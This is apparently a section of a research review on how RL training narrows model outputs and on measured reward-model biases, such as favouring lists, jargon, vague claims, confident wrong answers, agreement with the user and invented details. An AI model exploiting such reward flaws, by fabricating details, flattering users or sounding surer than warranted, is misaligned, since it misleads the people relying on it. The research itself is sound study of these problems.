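Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that evaluators are not the root of the problem. In their view, maximizing the average score narrows a model by itself. They imagine a model that chooses among whole answers, with a separate adjustable number for each, and training that proceeds in tiny, exact steps. If *p* is an answer's current probability and *a* is its advantage (here just its score minus the average score), then

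$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The probabilities appear on the right because training can only reinforce answers the model gives. If two answers have the same positive advantage, training reinforces the more common one more often, so it becomes even more common and its lead over the other grows.

Sinha and colleagues say that the argument works even when scores are equal, but their equation shows that the drift also requires some worse answers. If every answer the model might give scores 1, the average is also 1, every advantage is zero, and training changes nothing.

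The drift can be large when worse answers are present. Suppose a model gives the river 30% of the time, the weaver 20% and a bad answer 50%, and that both metaphors score 1 and the bad answer 0. Solving the equation shows that when the bad answer has fallen to 1%, the river is at 82% and the weaver at 17%. When the bad answer reaches 0.1%, they are at 93% and 7%. The weaver becomes rarer as a side effect of the model learning to avoid the bad answer. The drift slows as the bad answer disappears, because the advantages shrink, but in this idealized case it never quite stops.

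This process can override a quirk for a while. Suppose the river starts at 30% with a score of 1.00, the weaver starts at 10% with a score of 1.05, and the remaining 60% goes to a bad answer with a score of 0. The river's term in the equation is 0.18 and the weaver's is 0.06, so the river's lead grows at first despite its lower score. A developer who stopped training early would see the model favor the river, which the evaluator's ranking does not explain.

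In theory, a KL penalty prevents collapse when the two answers score equally. Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds with or without a penalty, but only "as long as the objective remains expected return", and a penalty changes the objective. When the river rises above its reference share, the penalty pulls it back, and the ideal solution returns the river and the weaver to their original ratio of 3 to 2.

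GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave either number the full reward. They used the standard penalty and tried several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of the runs, the model settled on one number. Usually this was 1, which the model had favored from the start, but in some runs it was 2. The reference model's preference can't explain those runs, so chance must have played a part.

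Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that chance can decide which correct answer a model settles on. They trained a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, using GRPO and no KL penalty. When the three correct outputs started out equally likely, each of the five runs still collapsed onto a single output, three on the first and one on each of the others. A small group of samples rarely contains each correct output equally often, and training reinforces whichever appears most. When one correct output started out even modestly more likely than the others, every run collapsed onto it.

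Once an answer becomes rare enough, it is hard for training to make it common again. With groups of eight samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups and gets no reinforcement in the rest. To counter this, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by how common the answer is.

### Noise and consistent quirks

It matters a good deal whether a reward model's preferences among good answers are random or consistent. The following argument is an inference from the ideal solution, and none of these papers tests it directly.

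Suppose there are many prompts, each with two equally good answers, one of which uses water imagery. The reference model gives both answers equally often, and β is 0.01. Suppose first that the reward model doesn't consistently score water imagery higher or lower, but noise makes the gap in score between the two answers vary from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On half of the prompts, the gap is large enough to make one answer at least 29 times as likely as the other after training. The trained model will therefore usually give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. But the more likely answer uses water imagery on only half of the prompts, so someone who read the model's answers to many different prompts would not notice a preference for it.

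Suppose instead that the reward model adds 0.05 to the water answer every time. The trained model then favors water by 148 to 1 on every prompt, which gives it a recognizable style. If the reward model has both the noise and this constant bonus, the trained model favors water on about 84% of prompts.

Real training probably favors consistent quirks even more than this, because a language model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt. Pushes in the same direction therefore add up, while random ones mostly cancel. Over 10,000 prompts, a consistent push of 0.01 adds up to 100, while random pushes of 0.05, though five times larger, typically add up to about 5. Training runs also tend to show the model each prompt only a few times (two or three passes through the data in the experiments by Lochab et al. and GX-Chen et al.), which leaves little opportunity to learn a preference peculiar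 to one prompt. The model can learn a quirk from every prompt where it applies, and can carry it over to prompts it has never seen.

Something similar may happen earlier, when the reward model learns from raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks tolerate a lot of random error in their labels but learn errors that consistently lean one way, such as those of raters who share the same working conditions. Suppose raters would otherwise be evenly split, but a tenth of the labels come from people whose conditions make them ten percentage points more likely to choose the water answer. The recorded split is then 51 to 49, and training with β = 0.01 turns that into odds of 55 to 1. The paper's evidence comes from other kinds of machine learning, not from an experiment with reward models.

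If two companies' reward models have unrelated noise, they will favor different answers to the same prompt about as often as the same one. A shared quirk, or a real taste that most raters share, such as typicality bias, would push both companies' models the same way.

Noise in the scores can still strengthen a style that a model already has. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on random rewards makes the output of many model families less varied. The paper attributes this to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a probability. A 20% limit lets a word's probability rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Researchers disagree about how much this asymmetry matters, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting results. If it does favor words that are already common, noisy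 evaluators at several companies could each strengthen a habit that their models shared before any evaluator scored them, and the result would look as if the evaluators had the same preference.

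## Do evaluators separate equally good answers?

Training can magnify a tiny gap in score, so it matters how large the gaps between equally good answers usually are. These gaps are easiest to measure on questions with several right answers, since nobody has to judge which right answer is better. Requests such as the one for a metaphor about time are closer to what people ask of assistants, but establishing that two answers to them are equally good takes ratings from many people.

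### Questions with several right answers

The Ties section of *REWARDBENCH 2* has 102 prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow." Malik and colleagues wrote them by hand, with some help from language models, and checked the right and wrong answers themselves. The Ties score combines two requirements: every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin must be larger than the spread among the right answers' scores. They wanted reinforcement learning to push a model toward right answers more strongly than it pushes the model toward only some of them.

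A reward model can succeed at both and still score one right answer well above the others. Suppose it scores red 3.0, green 2.5, indigo 2.0 and a wrong answer, brown, 0.5. All three right answers score higher than brown, and the gap between indigo and brown (1.5) is larger than the gap between red and indigo (1.0). Malik and colleagues mostly used β = 0.05 in their reinforcement learning. With that β and equal reference probabilities, the ideal solution makes red about 22,000 times as likely as green and 485 million times as likely as indigo.

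Dividing all the scores by 100 would cut the odds of red over indigo to 1.2 to 1 without changing the Ties result, because the test only compares the margins with each other. But the model would then be useless, because it would give indigo, a right answer, only 1.35 times as often as brown, a wrong one. If a developer wants every right answer to be at least a thousand times as likely as any wrong one, and no right answer to be more than twice as likely as another, the margin between right and wrong has to be about ten times the spread among the right answers, whatever the value of β. Ties only requires the margin to be larger than the spread.

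Malik and colleagues' main table lists 21 leading evaluators, with Ties scores from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100. The two highest scores went to versions of LMUnit, a language-model judge from the company Contextual AI. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average over all six sections, came tenth on Ties, with 81.2. Among general-purpose models acting as judges, Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2. The benchmark appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, but these judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

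Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models. They used 270,000 comparisons from the Tülu project, labeled by GPT-4o, and 80,000 that the company Skywork had selected from existing datasets. The table gives the Ties score of the reward model that did best overall for each combination of starting model and data.

| Starting model | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
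| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 49.1 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B after SFT | 73.1 | not listed | 83.1 |

Trained on the same combined data, the Qwen model scored 27 points higher than the similarly sized Tülu model after SFT. The size of each training step also mattered. With the smaller Tülu model after SFT and three passes through the Tülu data, the Ties score was 58.2 at one step size and 31.1 at a larger one. Raters' tastes can't explain differences between reward models that learned from the same comparisons. But some of these differences may come from wrong answers that scored too high, because the Ties score reflects both that failure and uneven scores among right answers.

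The scores also do not show which right answers a reward model favors, so they cannot show whether different reward models share a favorite. It is also unclear how well Ties scores predict variety after training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, but they tested the trained models on nine tasks that measure skill, not variety.

Researchers trying to improve evaluators can easily ignore arbitrary preferences among good answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests methods for improving language-model judges, leaves out the Ties prompts because they do not fit its evaluation setting. The remaining 1,763 prompts each have one good answer and three bad ones, so these preferences do not affect a judge's score.

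### People's ratings of open-ended answers

For open-ended requests, the best evidence comes from the human ratings in Infinity-Chat, where people often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Jiang and colleagues recruited 2,296 paid participants through the website Prolific. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers, saying which was better or that the two were similar. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. For some pairs, people chose every option on the comparison scale nearly equally often.

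Jiang and colleagues then scored the same answers with six of the top reward models on the original RewardBench and with four judges (GPT-4o and the open model Prometheus, each with two sets of instructions). Across all 750 rated answers, the correlation with people's average ratings was 0.330 for the typical reward model and 0.305 for the typical judge. The reward models ranged from 0.084 for one of Nvidia's to 0.462 for one from the Tülu project.

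Jiang and colleagues conclude that evaluators agree less with people when answers are of similar quality. When they dropped the answers that people had rated unusually high or low, 598 remained, and the reward models' average correlation with people's ratings fell to 0.21. GPT-4o's correlation, when it was asked about overall quality, fell from 0.43 to 0.28. They suggest that this is because developers train evaluators on answers that differ more clearly.

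That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because a correlation falls whenever the range of one of its variables narrows. Height and weight are correlated among adults in general, but much less so among adults who are all between 170 and 175 centimeters tall, even though the relation between height and weight has not changed. If *r* is the correlation over all the answers and *u* is the fraction of the ratings' original standard deviation that remains after the selection, the correlation to expect from narrowing alone is

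$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}$$

This assumes a straight-line relation between ratings and scores, with the same scatter throughout. If the ratings follow a bell curve, keeping the most similar 80%, 60% or 40% of them leaves *u* at 0.66, 0.46 or 0.30. Jiang and colleagues report correlations for these three cases. For each, they find the narrowest range of ratings that contains that share of the answers.

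| Share of answers kept | Reward models, expected | Reward models, observed | Judges, expected | Judges, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The calculation is rough, since real ratings on a five-point scale won't follow a bell curve exactly. But narrowing the range alone could account for most or all of the fall, so these figures are poor evidence that evaluators have special trouble with answers of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other ways of choosing similar answers, but all of them narrow the range too.

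One of their variations supports the simpler explanation. For each request, they chose the answers most similar to one another, instead of choosing similar answers from the whole collection. When they kept 40% of the answers this way, the reward models' correlation was between 0.28 and 0.33, depending on the method, hardly below the original 0.330. Some requests probably had better answers than others, so the ratings could still vary widely overall even though the answers to each request were close.

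This also makes the 0.330 harder to interpret. If the correlation pools answers to different requests, part of it could come from the evaluator recognizing which requests tend to get good answers. That ability is of little use in training, where the model learns from differences between the scores of answers to the same request. A correlation calculated separately for each request would be more informative, although it would be noisy with only 15 answers per request.

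Jiang and colleagues also report weaker agreement on answers that divided the raters, but this result depends on how they measured disagreement. For the 30 most disputed answers, the reward models' correlation was −0.07 by one measure and 0.38 by another, and the 0.38 is higher than the correlation for the full set. Thirty answers are too few to tell the two correlations apart with confidence. The narrower range of average ratings may also weaken agreement here, because an answer with an average near 1 or 5 can't have divided people much, so the disputed answers tend to have middling averages.

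Even a low correlation would not show that evaluators separate equally good answers, because a correlation measures whether scores and ratings rise together, not how far apart the scores are. That distance matters to Jiang and colleagues' argument that reward models give such answers very different scores and so lead training to overvalue one of them. A reward model that gave all the good answers nearly the same score, with tiny random differences, would do little harm. Its correlation would be near zero, but so could that of a model that gave scores several points apart.

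*Diverging Preferences* measures this more directly. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, its reward models assigned the higher-scoring answer a 58% to 76% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.3 to 1.2. If the two answers started out equally likely, even the smaller gap would make the higher-scoring one 25 times as likely as the other in the ideal solution at β = 0.1. So evaluators do separate answers that people consider about equally good, and by enough to matter, though many of these gaps may be noise.

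### Raters' taste for the familiar

A reward model may also score two equally good answers differently because raters do. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues, examined raters' typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it found that raters tend to favor the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct.

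The ratings in Infinity-Chat weakly suggest the same preference. Jiang and colleagues measured how probable each answer was according to 56 language models, averaging over its tokens (the pieces of text that models process). People tended to give more probable answers higher ratings, with an average correlation of 0.361. This was slightly higher than the correlation for reward models, which are trained to predict preferences. But the comparison did not control for quality, and more probable answers may be better for other reasons, such as being free of mistakes. Many of the 56 models had also been trained on preferences, so their probabilities may already reflect what raters like.

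To see what typicality bias would do in training, suppose that the score is the sum of an answer's quality *q* and a bonus for being probable:

$$R(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The number α is the strength of the bias. For two answers of equal quality, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

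so a researcher can estimate α by checking how raters' choices change with the ratio of the two probabilities. If α is 0.1 and the reference model gives the river 50% of the time and the weaver 20%, raters choose the river in 52.3% of comparisons. Few people would notice a bias that small.

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R/β). The bonus contributes a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the reference probability that was already there gives

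$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

Among answers of equal quality, training raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them so they add up to 1. The table shows the result for the three metaphors when α is 0.1.

| Metaphor | Reference model | β = 0.1 (power 2) | β = 0.05 (power 3) | β = 0.01 (power 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 65.8% | 78.1% | 99.6% |
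| Thief | 30% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 0.4% |
| Weaver | 20% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 0.004% |

An arbitrary preference for weavers could make the model's answers more varied, at least at a moderate β. Typicality bias can't do this when answers are equally good, because it always favors whichever answer was already more common. Collecting more comparisons would not remove this bias, because we would only be estimating the raters' biased preferences more accurately.

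The formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so an α from a study of average probabilities can't be used in it directly. If raters respond to how familiar the text is on average, the bonus depends on the log probability per token, and the power for an answer of *n* tokens becomes 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 1 and β = 0.05, the power is 2 for an answer of 20 tokens but only 1.1 for one of 200.

The effect also depends on which model's probabilities the raters' preferences follow. The evidence concerns base models, but reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. Suppose the base model used the river metaphor 50% of the time and the other two 30% and 20%, and SFT made all three equally common. If raters favor answers that are more probable under the base model, the ideal solution with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 raises the river's share from one third to 65.8%. Preference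 training would then undo some of the variety that the SFT examples had added.

Typicality bias could therefore make different companies' models more alike even if the companies don't coordinate or share a reward model. If their raters find the same kinds of answers familiar, training would push the models toward those answers, even if the models started out with different habits. A familiar answer here is one that is probable as a reply to the request, whether or not the word is common in general. The models' preference for "carrot" over "potato" in the One-Word Census is therefore not evidence against typicality bias.

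### Is a shared taste a quirk?

If most raters prefer the river, that preference is not a quirk by the earlier definition. It also makes some sense, because familiar wording is usually easier to follow and an unusual statement is more likely to contain a mistake. Comparing equally correct answers removes only some of these advantages, so part of what looks like typicality bias may be a sound judgment of quality.

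But the raters only said which of two answers was better. Nobody asked them how often a model should give each one, or whether millions of users should get the same metaphor. If 52.3% prefer the river, users who get the weaver would have preferred the other answer only slightly more often than users who get the river (52.3% versus 47.7% of the time). A model that gives the river 99.6% of the time, however, rarely offers a second idea to people who want one. A slight preference for the familiar answer is a reason to give it somewhat more often, but a weak reason to drop the others. The training objective is what turns that slight preference into giving the same answer almost every time.

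An answer that few people like best may also get a high score. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that combining the preferences of raters who judge by different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 45% of raters rank the metaphors weaver, river, thief, another 45% thief, river, weaver, and the remaining 10% river, weaver, thief. If raters compare every pair equally often, the river wins 55% of its comparisons, the weaver 50% and the thief 45%.

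The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores then put the river 0.13 above the weaver and the weaver 0.13 above the thief. With β = 0.05 and equal reference probabilities, the trained model would give the river 93% of the time, although only 10% of raters like it best. The reward model gets the comparisons right, but a single score per answer cannot show that most raters have a different favorite. A familiar answer has a good chance of winning this way because it can be many people's second choice.

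The majority preference also depends on who the raters are. Jiang and colleagues accepted only native English speakers, and 73% of those who gave their details were American or British. That is sensible for judging English text, but a metaphor that sounds familiar to this group may be new to other people who use the model. Most of a company's raters could therefore share a preference that most of its users don't.

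Even when raters share a taste, a reward model may exaggerate it. If raters choose the river 52.3% of the time, the accurate gap in score is 0.09. A reward model with a gap of 1.0 would predict that they choose it 73% of the time, and the excess would be a quirk if it recurred across prompts. The optimal-token study found that reward models overvalue frequent words, which suggests that such exaggeration may happen. Researchers could check by estimating α twice on the same pairs of answers, once from people's choices and once from the reward model's scores. They could start with Infinity-Chat, since 25 people compared each pair.

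## Which features of style reward models favor

Researchers can also compare people's choices with a reward model's scores for features other than familiarity. In a counterfactual audit, they change one feature of an answer's style, keep the content as similar as they can, and see how the score changes. If people think the edited version is worse but the reward model scores it higher, the reward model has made an error. A consistent preference for one version is a quirk only if people think the two are about equally good.

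### Auditing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two answers about the health benefits of exercise. One names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, and the other gives them in a numbered list. If a reward model scores the sentence 1.2 and the list 1.6, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 60% of raters would choose the list. A single gap could be noise, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 100 requests for each feature and collected three human judgments of each pair.

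A language model edits the answers, and it may change more than the researchers asked for. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore have it rewrite the original answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites, so any polish the editing adds should be in both. This doesn't always keep the content fixed. In their example of a longer answer, the edit adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, so the longer answer also has more information and more technical terms.

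Audits also differ in whether they count how often a reward model prefers one answer to another or measure the difference in scores. Suppose one reward model adds 0.01 to the score of every list and another adds 0.5. Both would choose the list in every pair where nothing else differed, but the second could have a far larger effect in training. Bharadwaj and colleagues count preferences, which shows the direction of a preference but not its strength.

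### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Bharadwaj and colleagues audited four reward models and three language-model judges for five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. On average, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, but the rate varied a lot by feature.

The evaluators chose the list 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists about as much, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. This is mostly a majority preference, which a reward model is supposed to learn. The preference for lists may also depend on the request. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested a newer Skywork reward model for seven formatting features. On a broad mixture of requests, the model favored only bold text. It also favored lists when users asked how to do an everyday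 task, where a list is often the best format.

In both the jargon and the vagueness tests, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. They chose jargon and vague claims much more often than people did. The vagueness test used research questions about language processing, which call for specific answers, so many of the vague choices were probably errors.

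Reward models can often disagree with people about flattery without consistently favoring it more than people do. They chose the flattering version about as often as people did, yet disagreed with people on about 41% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if two judges each chose it half the time at random. The reward models were therefore bad at predicting which flattering answers people would like.

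The disagreement rate also combines errors with quirks. Raters could call two answers equal, but the rate depends only on whether most of them preferred the edited version. If the reward model chooses the answer with jargon, that counts as a disagreement whether most raters called a tie, which makes the choice a quirk, or all of them preferred plain language, which makes it an error. Separating the two would require knowing the share of ties for each feature.

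### Length, hedging and the order of options

Errors are easier to identify on questions with one right answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test five reward models. One is an older model that the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The others are a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI and three from Skywork's second series, one of which led REWARDBENCH 2 at the time.

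To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues collected right and wrong solutions to grade-school math problems. They had a language model pad the right solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, while the wrong ones averaged 184. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Right solution short | Right solution padded |
|---|---|---|
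| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they had similar lengths, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers. The four newer models tend to favor short answers and sometimes score a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think this is a side effect of developers' efforts to remove the earlier preference for long answers.

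A reward model can penalize length on one kind of request and reward it on another. When Fein and colleagues had the same models score 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended requests, the DeBERTa model and all three Skywork models gave longer answers slightly higher scores (correlations of 0.07 to 0.17), while the Allen Institute's model gave them slightly lower scores (−0.06). These longer answers may have been better, whereas the padding in the math solutions added little.

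RM-Bench, another test, pairs right and wrong answers in several styles. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy condition, and the wrong answer has it in the hard condition. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced Skywork's second series of reward models, reports that one of the company's earlier models chose the right answer 88.9% of the time in the easy condition and 42.1% in the hard one, so style often outweighed correctness. The smallest model in the second series scored 90.3% and 54.8%, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists 97.6% and 93.5% for the best model in that series. Developers can evidently remove most of this error, though even the best model did a little worse in the hard condition.

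Hedging had a more consistent effect. Fein and colleagues compared plain statements of an answer with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Across four sets of questions, hedging the right answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. All five models lost accuracy, with losses ranging from 9 points for the DeBERTa model to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. These penalties were often larger than the reward for being right, though it's reasonable to prefer the plain statement when both versions are right. When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually preferred the confident one, although admitting doubt would have been more honest.

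All five also gave too much weight to the user's opinion. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favored the suggested answer 24% to 63% of the time.

Finally, Fein and colleagues listed four possible answers in the question and moved the right one from first place to last. The DeBERTa model was more accurate when the right answer came last, by 37 points on math questions. The other four models were generally more accurate when it came first, by up to 24 points on math, though one showed no difference on another set of questions. The order in which a user lists options has no bearing on which is best, so this preference would be a clear quirk if it carried over to questions such as which of three names suits a cat. However, the test covered only questions with one right answer.

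### Resemblance to particular models

A reward model might also favor the writing of a particular language model. To test this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to 2,400 requests, written by 24 language models, and measured how typical each answer was of ten models. If *s* is the log probability that a model assigns to an answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, then the answer's resemblance to model *m* is

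$$\Delta s_m(y) = s_m(y) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y)$$

Resemblance differs from typicality because subtracting the median of the other nine models removes most of what makes an answer probable to language models in general. For example, an answer with a log probability of −0.30 per byte under one model and a median of −0.35 under the others has a resemblance of 0.05 to that model. Fein and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the ranking of answers by resemblance and their ranking by score. The table gives the results for six of the ten models.

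| Resemblance to | DeBERTa | Allen Institute | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.23 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 |

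Most of the correlations are weak. Their average size is about 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores, and the largest, 0.37, corresponds to 14%. But all five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's writing. Two of them were built from Llama-3.1-8B and one from Qwen3-8B, so a preference for the model each was built from can't fully explain this.

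Unlike a counterfactual audit, this experiment compares different answers without holding quality fixed. Answers that resemble a good model's writing may be better. That would explain why resemblance to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the ten, had a negative correlation with every reward model's scores. It fits less well with the near-zero correlations for Gemma-3-12B, which is larger and newer than Qwen2.5-7B. Quality also doesn't easily explain the opposite signs for Llama-2-7B, although the DeBERTa model is such a weak judge that the signs of its correlations may be poor evidence about quality. To show that a preference is a quirk, researchers would need people to compare equally good answers in the two styles.

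### An automated search

These audits test features that someone already suspected, but Wang and colleagues used language models to search for new ones. One model reads a set of answers with their scores and proposes features that high-scoring answers seem to share. Another rewrites answers to add each feature. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but make the answer worse according to a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then tries variations on them. Finally, three models from different companies rewrite the answers, to check that the result doesn't depend on how one model edits.

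Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork's Llama 8B model, with 20 topics that ranged from Python debugging to dream interpretation. It produced 17 candidates, and 10 held up on new requests. The oddest finding was a preference for triple spaces between words. A typo in a single sampled answer led the search to try spelling mistakes, then doubled words, then extra spaces. Spelling mistakes and doubled words lowered the score, but triple spaces raised it by 0.41 on average in the batch the search used. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that increase predicts that 60% of raters would prefer the triple-spaced version. Claude preferred it 3% of the time. The effect appeared for most, but not all, conversational topics.

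A more harmful preference was for invented details in answers to questions about events that never happened. Adding such details raised an answer's score by 2.52, which predicts that 93% of raters would prefer the answer with the invented details. Claude preferred it only 16% of the time.

Both findings are errors by the reward model. The search could find only errors because it discards any feature that the judge doesn't count against an answer. A quirk would raise the reward model's score without affecting the judge's verdict. Researchers could look for quirks with nearly the same method by keeping the features that make no difference to the judge, preferably with people checking that the answers are equally good. Wang and colleagues also note that a language model may never learn some of these preferences, since its own answers seldom contain such features. For example, none of the original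 answers they checked had triple spaces.

### How reward models acquire these preferences

A reward model can learn a preference from slight imbalances in its training data. The four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study learned from the same Skywork dataset. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that dataset, when only one of the two answers had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn subtle patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

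Counting wins may account for some of this. A win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.18 for jargon. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus would score the answer with jargon higher in every pair where nothing else differed, while a majority of three raters with the same slight preference would choose it only 57% of the time. The reward model would look far more biased than the raters even though its preference was no stronger than theirs.

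However, this can't explain why people's average correlation was negative. In the training data, jargon may often have come with something else that raters liked, such as expertise. When the edits added jargon alone, people liked it less than the training data would suggest, but the reward models still rewarded it.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which comparisons a reward model can predict from general rules and which it has to memorize. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different selections of the same data, so that each comparison was in the training data of 20 copies and missing from that of the other five. The memorization score of a comparison is

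$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}[P(\text{winner}) \mid \text{in training}] - \mathbb{E}[P(\text{winner}) \mid \text{left out}]$$

where P(winner) is the probability that a copy gives to the answer the rater chose. If the copies that trained on a comparison average 90% and the others average 30%, the score is 0.6. The rest of the data would have led a reward model to expect the opposite result.

In one of their two datasets, high memorization scores were typical of comparisons where the rater chose a brief answer, sometimes a single word. When the longer or more complex answer won, copies of the reward model that had not seen the comparison could usually predict this. The reward models had apparently learned a general rule that longer answers win, and memorized the exceptions. They also generalized easily to answers that complied with the request, but had to memorize cases where the rater preferred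 a refusal. Memorized exceptions are little help in reinforcement learning, because the reward model scores new answers and must rely on its general rules.

The same dataset contained answers from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of memorization was which models had written the two answers. The reward models had learned to recognize the styles of models that raters generally liked, and they did badly on new comparisons where a usually unpopular model gave the better answer. This could help explain Fein and colleagues' results on resemblance. However, Verhoeven and colleagues measured only associations. They also deliberately trained the reward models for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new comparisons was best after one, so ordinary reward models may memorize less.

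### Do reward models lean the same way?

Because opposite preferences would push different companies' models apart, the table sorts the main findings by direction as well as by kind of preference.

| Feature | Kind of preference | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Mostly shared with people | Favored on average; depends on the request |
| Jargon | Errors and possible quirks, not separated | Favored on average by four models with the same training data |
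| Vague claims | Probably errors | Favored on average by the same four models |
| Padding in math solutions | Error | One model for, four against |
| Hedging | Error | All five against |
| Order of options | Error, and possibly a quirk | One model favors the last, four the first |
| Resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B | Unclear, because quality varied | All five for |
| Triple spaces, invented details | Error | Only one model tested |

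Most of these audits show that reward models make errors, and none completely isolates an arbitrary preference among equally good answers. But a preference strong enough to make a reward model choose a worse answer will also determine its choice between equally good ones. For example, a reward model that scores confident wrong answers above hedged right ones will very likely prefer the more confident of two equally sensible election forecasts. If several companies' reward models do this, their AI models will all learn to sound surer than they should.

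Agreement among five reward models is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each model's direction were a coin toss, all five would agree one time in 16. But three of Fein and colleagues' models share Skywork's training method, and if those three count as one, the chance rises to one in four. The Allen Institute's model may not be fully independent of them either, because Malik and colleagues, who built it, trained some of their reward models on comparisons that Skywork had selected.

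Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested a more varied group of five reward models from four teams. They used pairs of answers from the website Chatbot Arena in which style pointed to the answer that the user had rejected. The reward models agreed with the user on 20%, 23%, 34%, 36% and 51% of the pairs, so four of the five leaned clearly toward the same kind of style. These low scores are better evidence of a shared preference in style than of error, because the way the pairs were selected exaggerates how often the reward models were wrong. If 70% of people prefer the more elaborate of two answers, the pair enters this test only when the vote comes from the other 30%, and a reward model that correctly predicted the majority's preference would be marked wrong.

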